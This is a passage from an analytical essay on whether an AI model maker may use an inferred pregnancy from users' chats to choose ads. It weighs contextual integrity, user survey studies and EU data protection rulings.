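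An online bank follows the norms of banking because it is a bank, but a general-purpose assistant has no established setting from which to take its norms. To apply contextual integrity to a new technology like this, Diamantis explains, we look for an older setting with similar actors and similar information, and use its norms to judge the new information flow.

Applied to an inference by an assistant, the procedure has four steps:

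1. Describe the flow by its five parameters, entering the inferred attribute as the information type.
2. Choose an older setting that resembles the exchange.
3. Compare the parameters and note each departure from the older norm.
4. Weigh the interests of the people affected, general values and the purposes of the setting.

Several settings are plausible candidates. The last column of the table gives an educated guess at each norm, which a survey might correct.

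| Setting | Resemblance to an assistant | Likely norm for a suspected pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Answers questions about nausea and folic acid | Keep it confidential |
| Librarian | Finds information on any subject | Do not reveal what a reader looked up |
| Friend | Remembers earlier conversations | Say nothing until she announces it |
| Shop assistant | Recommends products | Suggest a pram, but do not tell outsiders |
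| Search engine | Answers typed questions without charge | Show sponsored results that match the words typed |

The friend is probably the least suitable comparison because a friend has no advertisers, although assistants often sound like one. Participants in the June 2026 discussion that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider record were concerned that humanlike descriptions of AI agents can hide commercial incentives and conflicts of interest.

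### The doctor and the sales clerk

Suppose the company uses the user's health questions to place a pram ad beside its answer about flats. She clicks, and the seller learns that she is probably pregnant. The subject is the user, the recipient is the seller, the information type is a probable pregnancy, and the transmission principle is payment. The company counts as the sender because it chose the audience for the ad.

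A doctor whose patient asked the same health questions would also suspect that she was pregnant. Medical confidentiality would cover that suspicion even if the patient had never said so, since diagnoses are themselves inferences. If the doctor told a pram shop for a fee, both the recipient and the transmission principle would breach the norm. The fourth step supports the same verdict, because the doctor and the shop would make money while the patient lost control over who heard her news. Patients who expected doctors to do this might also put off asking about folic acid, which would defeat the purposes of medicine. On this comparison, the specification should forbid the flow.

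Now suppose she asks a department store clerk the same questions. The clerk forms the same suspicion and mentions that prams are on the second floor. She goes up, and the staff there can guess why she has come. Nobody has breached a norm of shopping, because customers expect salespeople to use what they have just heard. The fourth step is also favourable, because she may well need a pram, the store gets a sale, and a marketplace exists to bring buyers and goods together. On this comparison, the specification should permit the flow.

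The facts and the inferred attribute are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends entirely on the choice of setting. But both comparisons lead to the same verdict on other flows. Target's pregnancy predictions shocked people even though Target was a department store. A clerk is free to guess during the conversation, but that freedom probably doesn't extend to a file the store keeps for next year, and it certainly doesn't extend to telling the customer's employer.

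If the user is asking on her sister's behalf, the doctor or the clerk would probably find out. The doctor would ask whether she was pregnant before treating her, and the clerk's remark about prams would prompt her to say that the vitamins were for someone else. The ad system has no such exchange with her, and an analyst who compared only the five parameters would miss this departure from both settings.

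### Objections to borrowed norms

Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, objects to borrowing norms from another setting at all. Nissenbaum, for example, argued that search companies should keep web searches confidential, as librarians do with their readers' searches. Prégent finds this inconsistent with Nissenbaum's own theory, in which norms have authority because a particular context shaped them over time to suit its purposes. The library's norms have no such history on the web. An analyst who borrows them also has to select the similarities between the two settings and disregard the differences. Prégent would allow a comparison only within a single context, as when a library replaces paper records with a computer.

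Under this restriction, the theory could assess an AI assistant that helps doctors in a clinic but not a general one like ChatGPT. Prégent accepts this consequence, and holds that when a technology severely disrupts a context, analysts can apply contextual integrity to it only in retrospect. A company writing a specification can't wait for that. The objection is also weaker against a single exchange than against the assistant as a whole. Someone who asks about folic acid wants health advice, and has much the same reasons for wanting discretion whether a doctor or an assistant provides it. But the company is not a doctor and has not taken on a doctor's obligations, and Nissenbaum insists that roles matter. The medical comparison therefore gives the company a reason to adopt a norm of confidentiality, but does not establish that such a norm already binds it.

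Diamantis accepts the library comparison for the sake of argument. To get a library card for a son, Diamantis had to hand over a driving licence, and handing over a false one would have been a crime. If a search engine is like a library, Google would be allowed to require proof of identity before anyone runs a search. The doctor comparison has similar drawbacks for users. Doctors take a full history, keep records for years and sometimes have a duty to report what they learn. A company could use this comparison to defend keeping a permanent medical file on every user.

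Companies can also propose their own comparisons. Google would probably describe its users as consumers of its services rather than as researchers in a library. Advertisers and the websites in the search results would describe the setting differently again. Diamantis worries that each of these descriptions is accurate and that contextual integrity offers no way to choose between them. A fair-minded judge can't simply adopt the user's description. The company also has better-paid advocates, and it wrote the privacy policy, which may be the only evidence of what both sides expected.

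For assistants, the company's most important advantage is that it designs the setting. In January 2026, ChatGPT looked little like a shop. Since then, OpenAI has added ads, a self-service system for buying them and, in tests, chatbots sponsored by businesses. A company that adds such features can later cite them as evidence that its users expect to be sold things. According to Diamantis, a company can shift norms this way as long as each step is too small for anyone to protest, because each accepted practice becomes the standard for judging the next. Mistaken court decisions add to the shift, because a company that wrongly loses can alter its practice slightly and try again, while users can't easily reopen a case they wrongly lost, and people get used to the practice in the meantime.

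The computer scientist Noah Apthorpe calls a related tactic "context gaming". Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarize his argument that organizations can use misleading design to make a questionable flow seem normal. Apthorpe would add a separate test of whether the company needs the data for its stated purpose. That test doesn't depend on user expectations, but a company can weaken it by defining the purpose broadly, for example as "relevant advertising", which requires a lot of data.

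### What an assistant is for

The fourth step depends on the purposes of the setting, and the companies that make assistants disagree about what those are. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published about three weeks before the first ads, describes a "personal super-assistant" that could help everyone learn and do almost anything. It argues that ads widen access because the revenue lets more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits, either for free or on the Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States. On this view, ads serve the assistant's purpose, because a user who can't afford a subscription still gets her answer about folic acid.

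OpenAI also promises that ads will not influence answers and that it will put users' trust before revenue. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is some evidence that ads won't make people stop confiding in the assistant. It's weaker evidence about the use of inferred attributes, because users can't lose trust over a use they don't know about.

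Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* describes a different purpose. It compares an assistant to a notebook or a clean chalkboard, and many of its conversations to talks with a trusted adviser. Anthropic argues that people have learned to expect sponsored results in a search engine, but they tell an assistant more than they would type into a search box. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant that depends on ads has a reason to consider whether it could sell something, as well as what might be wrong. Even ads kept separate from the answer would reward the company for keeping people in conversation longer. Anthropic has commercial reasons for this position, since it earns its money from businesses and subscribers. It acknowledges that the choice has drawbacks and that other companies might reasonably decide differently.

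SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned in the week the ads began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, reprinted as DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Hitzig does not consider ads immoral, and she grants that they can keep powerful assistants available to people who can't pay. But for years users told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they believed that it had "no ulterior agenda", and she fears that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet understands. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but thought that the revenue would give the company strong reasons to override those principles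 later.

She also argues that companies don't have to choose between running ads and excluding people who can't pay. Businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge that subsidizes free access, much as American telecom companies contribute to a fund for rural and low-income customers. If a company does run ads, a board that includes users' representatives could make binding decisions about which conversational data the company may use for advertising. Or users could put their data in a cooperative like Switzerland's MIDATA, whose members decide case by case whether to share their health records with researchers.

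OpenAI's argument that ads fund free access supports showing ads, but it gives much less support to choosing them by inferred attributes. OpenAI already sells advertising in the European Economic Area, where it does not yet offer personalized ads, so ads can bring in some revenue without profiling users. To justify inferring a pregnancy, OpenAI would have to show how much extra revenue the inference brings and how much free access that revenue pays for, but it gives neither figure in its statement of its case.

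Hitzig's argument can yield a definite rule. If users confided on the understanding that no advertiser was involved, that understanding was part of the transmission principle, and the company can't change it afterwards for information it already holds. The specification could bar the company from choosing ads by anything users said before ads began in their country, or by anything inferred from it. The rule depends on what users believed, and Hitzig offers her own judgement about that but no survey. It also wouldn't protect a user who asked about folic acid last week, after ads had begun.

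Neither side's account of the purpose is plainly wrong, so the charge of indeterminacy is hardest to answer here. The sociologist James Rule, in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (2019), doubts that conscientious analysts with the same facts would necessarily reach the same conclusions. Michael Birnhack, a legal scholar quoted by Diamantis, argues that the procedure looks neutral but that many of its stages require value judgements, which vary from person to person. Diamantis adds that the theory does not rank the values to be weighed, such as freedom, efficiency, security and democracy, or settle whether they outrank the purposes of the context. One analyst could prioritise free access and another candid advice, and both would have applied the theory correctly.

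### What remains of the procedure

Nissenbaum now thinks an analyst can describe the flow and go straight to interests, values and purposes, without first finding a comparable older practice. This avoids Prégent's objection, but it makes the evaluation depend more on the step that Rule and Birnhack distrust. Nissenbaum replies that, where no established norm exists, her theory is no worse off than any other account of privacy that relies on social norms. Diamantis allows that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available.

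Nissenbaum warned in 2011 against thinking of the internet as a mainly commercial enterprise. Her warning is a reason to resist the company's description of its users as consumers, but it does not prove that the user's description is right. She also hopes that a clear-eyed evaluation will expose norms that merely suit the powerful. That hope is reasonable if the evaluator is independent, but people who write specifications seldom are.

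Unlike a court, a company writing a specification can settle some of these questions before any dispute arises. Diamantis suggests three repairs to the theory: give priority to one party's view of the setting, rank the values, and prohibit some practices in every context. Diamantis doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity, but a company that wants usable rules can adopt them either way. It could specify that the user's view of the setting prevails, and that an inferred pregnancy is never shared with an employer or insurer.

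*The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarizes a more principled basis for such prohibitions, proposed by Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin. Their proposal sets a minimum for each of ten basic human capabilities, including bodily health and the ability to form relationships. An information flow that pushes someone below any minimum is unjust, even if it serves the purposes of its context. A gain in one capability can't make up for the loss of another, so if an employer's health programme damaged workers' relationships at work, better health wouldn't compensate for that. The company would still have to judge where each minimum lies, so the proposal reduces the indeterminacy without removing it.

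Much of the original procedure is still usable. The company must still judge an inference by its own type, whatever comparisons it makes, so it cannot argue that the user's questions were harmless. The comparisons are useful if the company makes several and treats none as decisive. It can permit a flow that is acceptable in every plausible setting and forbid one that is acceptable in none. The pram ad beside the answer about flats falls between these two cases, because it is acceptable in some settings but not in others.

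For such cases, Nissenbaum proposes that companies that process data should bear the burden of proving that the results cause no harm and meet the expectations of individuals and society. If the specification adopts this principle, a disputed flow stays forbidden until the company has shown this. Adding a shop or a search engine to the list of comparisons then doesn't help the company, because one permissive setting is not enough to allow the flow. Nissenbaum extends the principle to people whom a system classifies wrongly, so the company would have to consider how the pram ad affects the user who was asking for her sister as well as the one who is pregnant.

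## Measuring what users accept

In the last section, we could only guess what a doctor, a friend or a shop assistant may do with a suspicion that someone is pregnant. A company can replace some of this guesswork by asking its users. Researchers either ask people to rate hypothetical information flows, or show people what a model infers from their own data and record how they react.

The first method is the vignette survey. The researcher writes a short scenario with a slot for each parameter of the flow, and software fills the slots at random. One respondent might read that OpenAI had her consent to tell a seller of baby goods about her pregnancy, and another that it told a booking service without asking. Because the slots vary independently, the researcher can estimate the effect of the recipient separately from the effect of consent.

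Respondents to such a survey must imagine the inference, which is hard. Monteiro and colleagues cite *Beyond PII* (2025) as evidence that users struggle to anticipate what a model can infer from their text. A casual mention of a favourite restaurant or workplace jargon may let a model guess a person's location or occupation. The second method avoids this problem, but it is slow and needs participants who are willing to share their data.

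Researchers also have to decide whom to ask. *CIDER* (2026), a dataset about disclosures between individuals, covers the views of the sender, the subject and the recipient, including cases where the sender's AI assistant passes the information on. Studies of assistants usually cover only the user's views, so if a user asked about folic acid for her pregnant sister, the sister's views would be left out.

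### The Reflective Layer

Monteiro and colleagues used the second method with 18 American adults who regularly used ChatGPT. In a session of about 90 minutes, each participant uploaded an export of their chats to a tool called the Reflective Layer, which showed inferences beside the messages that supported them.

The tool analysed up to 100 recent conversations, taking at most four of the user's messages from the beginning and end of each. A small language model extracted factual observations from the messages. A stronger model combined these with related observations from other conversations and produced inferences in six categories: identity, personality traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. It also gave each inference a confidence score and a sensitivity score. It based the sensitivity score on the type of information, the social context, whether the user would expect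 the inference, and what harm disclosure could do. After the tool merged duplicates, the average participant had 411 inferences from 208 messages, about two per message.

Participants could not rate 411 inferences in one sitting, so they picked the one that stood out to them in each category, and the tool added the most sensitive one remaining. This gave 215 inferences rather than 216, because one participant had only one inference about relationships. On five-point scales, participants rated how accurate, useful, intrusive and surprising each inference was, and how comfortable they were with it. They then explained their reasoning in an interview and sketched the limits they wanted.

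On the whole, the 18 participants were more curious than distressed. They rated their comfort with the system having made an inference at 3.97 out of 5 on average, and one compared the experience to reading a journal. Still, 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Users were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had an average comfort score of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected and 4.82 for the 82 that scored lowest on both measures. One woman did not dispute that she might be socially isolated, but she was disturbed that the system could work it out from her earlier conversations.

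Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences accurate. They were uncomfortable with 15 of these, which Monteiro and colleagues classify as exposure. They thought 23 of the 166 were not worth the system knowing, and these may overlap with the 15. For example, a participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

Another 22 inferences made participants uncomfortable because they were wrong, which is misrepresentation. In one case, the system took a detail from a job description that a participant had pasted in and treated it as a fact about them. Participants were uncomfortable with about two-thirds of the wrong inferences (22 of the roughly 34 with low accuracy ratings), but with only 15 of the accurate ones, or one in eleven.

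### Comfort with different recipients

Participants also rated their comfort with three uses of each inference. The table gives the average rating out of 5 and the categories that drew the most restrictive and most permissive responses.

| Inferences | AI platform, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to show relevant ads | Third-party tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 215 | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
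| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |

Participants were more comfortable with the platform using an inference about their relationships than with advertisers using one about their interests. They explained that they had chosen to use the platform and got help in return, but had no such arrangement with advertisers. Some feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as health conditions.

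These averages don't give a rule for pregnancy. The study puts health status under identity and family under relationships, so pregnancy could belong to either category. Ratings also varied widely within each category.

Monteiro and colleagues then modelled how several ratings together predicted comfort with each use. When participants thought an inference was valuable for the system to know, they were more comfortable with the platform using it, but no more comfortable with advertisers using it. Surprise clearly reduced comfort with advertisers but not with the platform. So a company can't assume that users who welcome an assistant's knowledge of their pregnancy will also welcome pram ads based on it.

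The sample of 18 people was small, young and very familiar with AI, and 15 of them used language models daily. People who find such inferences alarming may also be less willing to upload their chats for a study. The averages don't describe a typical inference, because the tool chose half of the 215 inferences for their sensitivity. The Reflective Layer is also a research tool, and OpenAI's systems may infer quite different things from the same chats.

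A more serious limit for writing a specification is that recipient and purpose changed together. Participants considered the platform using inferences to improve conversations and advertisers using them to show ads, but never the platform using them to choose ads, which is how ChatGPT's advertising works. Their low ratings for advertisers therefore don't show whether they object to advertisers learning about them or to anyone using such inferences for advertising. OpenAI's promise not to share chats or memories would largely address the first objection but not the second.

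### A vignette survey of 300 users

A vignette survey can separate recipient from purpose. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, each of whom rated 30 scenarios in which their conversations had gone to somebody else. The scenarios varied seven factors:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company;
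- the recipient's location;
- the purpose, such as research or personalized advertising;
- the subject of the conversations;
- whether the user was asked for consent, merely informed, or not informed;
- whether the conversations were anonymized;
- whether identifying details were removed.

These factors allow 10,080 different scenarios. Respondents rated each one they saw for appropriateness and for concern, on scales from 0 to 100.

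Only the last three factors, all of them safeguards, had a detectable effect on appropriateness. Not informing users lowered it by 4.2 points compared with asking for their consent. Leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2.0 points, and failing to anonymize the conversations lowered it by 1.4. Ratings barely differed between a hospital and an insurer, or between improving AI services and personalizing ads.

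The safeguards affected acceptability more than the recipient did, but they did not make sharing acceptable. In the fitted model, sending all of a user's conversations to an American hospital to improve AI services scores about 41 with every safeguard and about 34 with none, both below the neutral point of 50. Informing users scored about as well as asking for their consent, so the result is stronger evidence against sharing data secretly than for requiring consent. Tran and colleagues doubt that notice and consent can protect chatbot users, because the systems are too complex and opaque for consent to mean much.

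### Reconciling the two results

The studies seem to disagree about how much the recipient matters. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, average comfort was 1.17 points lower for advertisers than for the platform, or 29 per cent of the scale's range. Tran and colleagues found differences of at most two points in 100 between recipients. The larger survey could easily have detected a gap of 29 points, so its sample size does not explain the disagreement.

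The most likely reason the two studies differ is that they asked about different recipients. Every scenario in the vignette survey sent ChatGPT conversations to another party. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the smaller study's five-point ratings come to 69 for the platform, 40 for advertisers and 34 for third-party tools. The average appropriateness rating in the vignette survey was 37.6, close to the ratings for advertisers and third-party tools, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed. In a separate part of the survey, respondents were fairly willing to let chatbots use their chat history for more personalized answers, with an average of 63. Both studies therefore suggest that users distinguish sharply between the service they chose and everyone else, but much less among outsiders.

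Purpose may matter more than the vignettes suggest. When Tran and colleagues asked directly about using chat history to improve product recommendations, average willingness was 47, well below the 63 for personalized answers. The long scenarios may have hidden such differences, since the median respondent finished the entire survey in 17 and a half minutes, which leaves at most 35 seconds for each scenario and its seven details. The scenarios also omitted the sender, so by Engelmann and Nissenbaum's standard they did not fully describe a flow. Finally, they covered raw conversations, not the inferences drawn from them. Someone who would let a company see her question about folic acid might still object to the company concluding that she is pregnant.

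The evidence on wrong inferences is more consistent. *"I Know Even If You Don't Tell Me"* (Asthana et al., 2024) reports experiments in which people answered questions about themselves to get public art recommendations. They gave more restrictive consent for inferences that were sensitive or incorrect, and for the answers that had led to them.

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference when people judged inferences from their own phones. The study's app drew five inferences about each of 465 Americans from their calendar, contacts, location and a few photos. Participants were comfortable with 66 per cent of the inferences they rated accurate, but with only 27 per cent of those they rated extremely inaccurate. This contrasts with earlier research, which had suggested that people find accurate inferences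 creepy and wrong ones a relief. Some participants did enjoy a flattering mistake, such as an overestimate of their income, but one who was broke worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe such an overestimate.

A company therefore can't treat a wrong inference as harmless just because it reveals nothing true. If the user asked on her sister's behalf, these results suggest that she would probably object more to the label "pregnant" than a pregnant user would. But neither average predicts how a particular woman would react, and a pregnant user who has told nobody may object most of all.

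### One disclosure, two recipients

In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled American adults and found that they had two recipients in mind when they talked to an assistant, the helper in the conversation and the company that stores what they say. Surveys tend to treat the assistant as a single recipient. Six participants thought mainly of the helper and disclosed more freely to an assistant than to people, because it needed the facts and wouldn't judge them. Three thought mainly of the company and were more guarded than they would be with someone they trusted.

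This distinction helps explain why people's answers about assistants vary so much with the wording of the question. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60 per cent of respondents would prefer an AI system to a human for reading sensitive documents if the system neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17 per cent of disabled respondents would prefer the AI system if a technology company received the images. A question about what "ChatGPT" may know is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether anyone at OpenAI, or any of its other systems, will also have the information.

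The interviews also show why a single rating of "memory" would be hard to interpret. Seven participants welcomed an assistant that remembered their disability, because it saved them from explaining it again. But assistants also brought up remembered information where it wasn't relevant. One that had stored information about a participant's caregivers kept suggesting that they loosen the cap on a water bottle. Another participant, who did research for clients, found that the assistant had attributed a client's work to the participant, much as it might attribute a sister's pregnancy to the user. Participants judged each reuse by whether it was relevant to the task, and they could not specify in advance what would be relevant. One didn't mind an assistant remembering skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health".

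Some participants never stated their disability. One believed that ChatGPT had inferred their blindness from the material they uploaded. Taheri and colleagues describe an inferred disability as a disclosure that the sender never made, consistent with Nissenbaum's view that an inference can count as newly acquired information. The study had only 12 participants, several of whom worked in technology, so a company can't use it to estimate how common any of these views are. It is useful for identifying distinctions that a larger survey should include.

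### From acceptance to legitimacy

If a company ran a better survey that varied recipient and purpose separately, and most users accepted the pregnancy inference, that would be evidence about the norms people hold. But contextual integrity also requires norms to be legitimate, and people can accept an information flow for reasons that don't justify it.

Users may accept a data practice because they are resigned to it. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study was comfortable with the platform, having "consented and signed away that violation" in return for help with emails. The participant may have considered this a fair exchange, or may have accepted it because no other terms were available. A comfort rating of 4 would not distinguish between the two. Tran and colleagues' respondents generally doubted that their chats would stay private, yet 47 per cent had discussed health or wellness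 with ChatGPT. This doesn't establish that they approved of the risk.

People's ability to refuse also depends on what other help they have. A blind participant interviewed by Taheri and colleagues could be careful with assistants because they had a sighted spouse and a paid visual interpreter. People without such help may disclose more while objecting just as strongly. To separate approval from resignation, a survey could ask what users would choose if refusing had no downside, and compare the answers of people who have alternatives with those of people who don't.

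Some people accept a practice because they don't know about it. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants learned only during the interview that assistants retain memories. A user who says she is happy with ads in ChatGPT probably doesn't know that clicking one can reveal to a pram seller that she is likely to be pregnant. Her answer is about ads as she understands them, so the company can't count it as acceptance of that disclosure. A survey would have to describe the whole information flow, including what the recipient can conclude, before asking for a rating.

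Averages can also hide the objections of the people with the most at stake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 users rate the use of a pregnancy inference for ads. The 950 who are not pregnant give it 4 out of 5, and the 50 who are pregnant give it 1. The average is 3.85, above the 3.75 that Monteiro and colleagues recorded for the platform, even though all the pregnant users object. *Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising* raises a similar concern, based on research on ads, that people with health, financial, relationship or behavioural problems may need stricter protection than others. A company should therefore report separate ratings for the people with the most at stake and for those whom the inference wrongly describes.

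Minority interests don't always favour restriction, however. Memory makes an assistant easier to use for disabled users who type slowly or are tired of explaining themselves. Taheri and colleagues point out that these users would be worse off if a company weakened memory because most users disliked it. Similarly, adults may resent a system that estimates their age, but OpenAI uses such estimates to keep ads away from children. Under the fourth thesis, a flow that serves important interests can be legitimate even if a majority dislikes it.

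Finally, learning about a practice can make people more or less accepting of it, apparently depending on what they see and how they see it. After seeing what the app inferred about them, Radway and colleagues' participants were less comfortable letting apps use their photos, location, calendar and contacts. Comfort fell most among those who found the inferences accurate and disturbing. About half said they would change how they granted permissions, though some may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers. But Monteiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which seeing a privacy dashboard made people less concerned, and their own participants were mostly curious.

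The timing of a survey therefore matters. Users can't give informed ratings before they know about an inference, and after living with it for years they may rate it out of habit. A company that repeated its survey every year and always adopted the latest result could produce the gradual shift in norms that Diamantis warns about by waiting for objections to fade. It would do better to survey informed users before introducing a practice and keep that result as the baseline. A later rise in comfort would then justify looser rules only if the company could point to a change other than users' familiarity with the practice, such as a new safeguard.

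Survey results are therefore more useful for blocking a flow than for approving one. If informed users reject a flow, the company has evidence that it breaches their expectations, and under Nissenbaum's proposal must then justify it on other grounds. If they accept it, the company still has to check that they could have refused and that the people most affected agree. On present evidence, users reject giving advertisers an inference that someone is pregnant. They would probably accept use of that inference within a conversation about folic acid. Nobody has yet asked them whether OpenAI may use it to choose an ad, which is the most important question for ChatGPT.

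## Meeting the legal minimum

Some places have laws that restrict using an inferred pregnancy to choose ads, regardless of what users would accept. A specification has to satisfy those laws before anyone weighs norms or survey results. Women in Berlin, Los Angeles and Salt Lake City could ask an assistant the same three questions and have quite different rights over what it infers about them.

### Inferences as personal data in Europe

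The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any information that relates to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his marked exam script. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the examiner's comments were his personal data, because opinions and assessments count if they relate to someone by their content, purpose or effect. A label of "pregnant" on a user's account would count too, even if she isn't pregnant. Europe's data protection authorities advised in 2007 that information need not be true to be personal data.

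Under the GDPR's accuracy principle, the company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are used for. The user can demand a correction, and the company must then tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This helps when the company has already passed on a false label. But if a pram seller guessed from the user's click that she was pregnant, OpenAI never sent the seller a label and arguably has nobody to inform.

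Whether an entry is wrong depends on its purpose. The CJEU observed in *Nowak* that a candidate can't "correct" his wrong answers after the exam, because the script is meant to record what he knew on the day. A record of the user's questions is accurate in both versions of the example, and only the label "pregnant" can be wrong. An entry such as "60 per cent likely to be pregnant" is harder to judge, since it can be a sound estimate about users like her even if she isn't pregnant. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a similar law in Britain, advises companies to mark such outputs as statistical guesses rather than facts. Neither law specifies how accurate a guess must be.

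### Sensitive facts reached by inference

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data, such as data that reveals someone's health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception like explicit consent applies. Processing includes collecting, storing and using data, so the ban applies when a system infers one of these attributes, even if the company never shares it.

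The CJEU extended this ban to inferences in *Case C-184/20* (2022), which concerned public declarations of interests rather than advertising. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded institutions to file these declarations, and its ethics commission published most of each one online. A declaration could name the person's partner, so readers could infer that person's sexual orientation. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Processing of personal data that may indirectly reveal sensitive information* explains that ordinary data now receive the stronger protection if someone can derive a sensitive fact from them by deduction or cross-referencing.

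A year later, in Case C-252/21, the CJEU considered a system much like OpenAI's pixel. Meta used cookies and similar tools to collect data about Facebook users' visits to other websites, and linked the data to their accounts. The court held that Article 9 applies if such data can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else, even if the information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to discover it.

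This ruling settles much of the pregnancy example. Users have the same protection against the label whether or not they are pregnant. An ad system that matches prams to conversations by comparing lists of numbers is not exempt just because it lacks a concept of pregnancy. If the user mentions her sister, the ban also protects the sister.

The court left the German judges to decide whether the visits revealed sensitive facts. *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* criticizes it for giving little guidance on when they would. The difficulty is general, because almost any data might reveal something sensitive to a capable enough AI system, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) points out. A broad reading of Article 9 could cover a user's entire chat history, while a narrow one would miss the combination of folic acid and larger flats.

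The CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* judgment of October 2024 supports a fairly broad reading. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and the court held that the customers' orders were health data even when the medicines needed no prescription. It was enough that customers probably bought the medicines for themselves. Questions about nausea and folic acid seem at least as revealing as an order for cold remedies. The court did not specify a minimum probability, so a company has to choose its own threshold and defend it.

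### Limits on choosing ads

Meta argued in C-252/21 that it could personalize ads without consent because its contract with users required it or because it had a legitimate interest. The CJEU was not persuaded, reasoning that people who use a free social network can't reasonably expect the operator to use their data for personalized ads without asking. This reasoning contradicts the premise, which Nissenbaum also criticizes, that providing a service entitles a company to its customers' data.

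A user's consent does not remove every legal limit on using their data for advertising. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, accepted Facebook's terms in 2018 and then regularly received ads aimed at gay men, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024). He had never shared his sexual orientation on the platform, but he had mentioned it at a public panel discussion. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024) established that a social network can't use all the data it holds for targeted advertising without restricting it by time or type. The court also held that his public remark did not entitle Meta to analyse other data about his orientation. Meta said it does not use special category data to personalise ads, according to the BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads*.

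For an assistant, this means that even a user who turns on ad personalization has not agreed to the use of every conversation she has ever had. If she announces her pregnancy on Instagram, the company still may not search her chats for the due date. The court did not set a number of days or list the permitted data, so the specification has to do both, for instance by allowing ad selection to use only conversations about shopping and travel from the last 30 days.

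The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than the GDPR by banning online platforms from targeting ads through profiling based on special categories of data, even if users consent. However, it defines an online platform as a service that disseminates users' content to the public, and a private conversation with an assistant fits that definition poorly.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed amending these rules in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. An earlier, leaked draft would have given special protection only to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, objected that shopping preferences can indicate that a woman is pregnant before she knows. It also described a courier company that infers an illness from a worker's lunchtime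 visits to a clinic. Under the draft, the company could have kept that inference on file for decisions about promotion.

The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal, so the judgments on inferred sensitive data still stand. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

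The Commission's published proposal would also have changed the definition of personal data. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, data would have been personal for a given organization only if that organization could identify the individual. A pram seller could then have argued that the click reference OpenAI adds to the seller's web address was not personal data until the visitor gave her name. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this change in October 2026 and kept the existing definition.

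A proposed exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI is more important for assistants. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, a company could rely on the exception only if it did not aim to process sensitive data but some remained anyway. A company that deliberately infers pregnancies to sell prams would not qualify, but one whose ad system reaches the same customers without a pregnancy label might claim that it does. That would revive a defence the CJEU rejected in C-252/21, that the company did not aim to obtain sensitive data.

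None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament to settle its position in February, after which the institutions can negotiate a final text. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the draft two parliamentary committees published in June largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards. But *Digital Omnibus*, a notice dated 7 December 2026 from the Swedish business association Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks have paused because its largest group is divided. A specification written now should follow the current GDPR.

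### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protected inferences much less well than the data people provide. In 2014 the CJEU had ruled that the facts in officials' legal analysis of residence permit applications were the applicants' personal data, but that the analysis itself was not. *Nowak* defined personal data more broadly but still tied the right of correction to the purpose of the record. Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded that the court saw data protection as a way to check what goes into a decision, and left the quality of the reasoning to other laws. On that view, a user could correct her date of birth but might have no way to contest a company's opinion that she was unreliable.

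They proposed a right that would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, and that companies use for important decisions although they are hard to verify. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for it;
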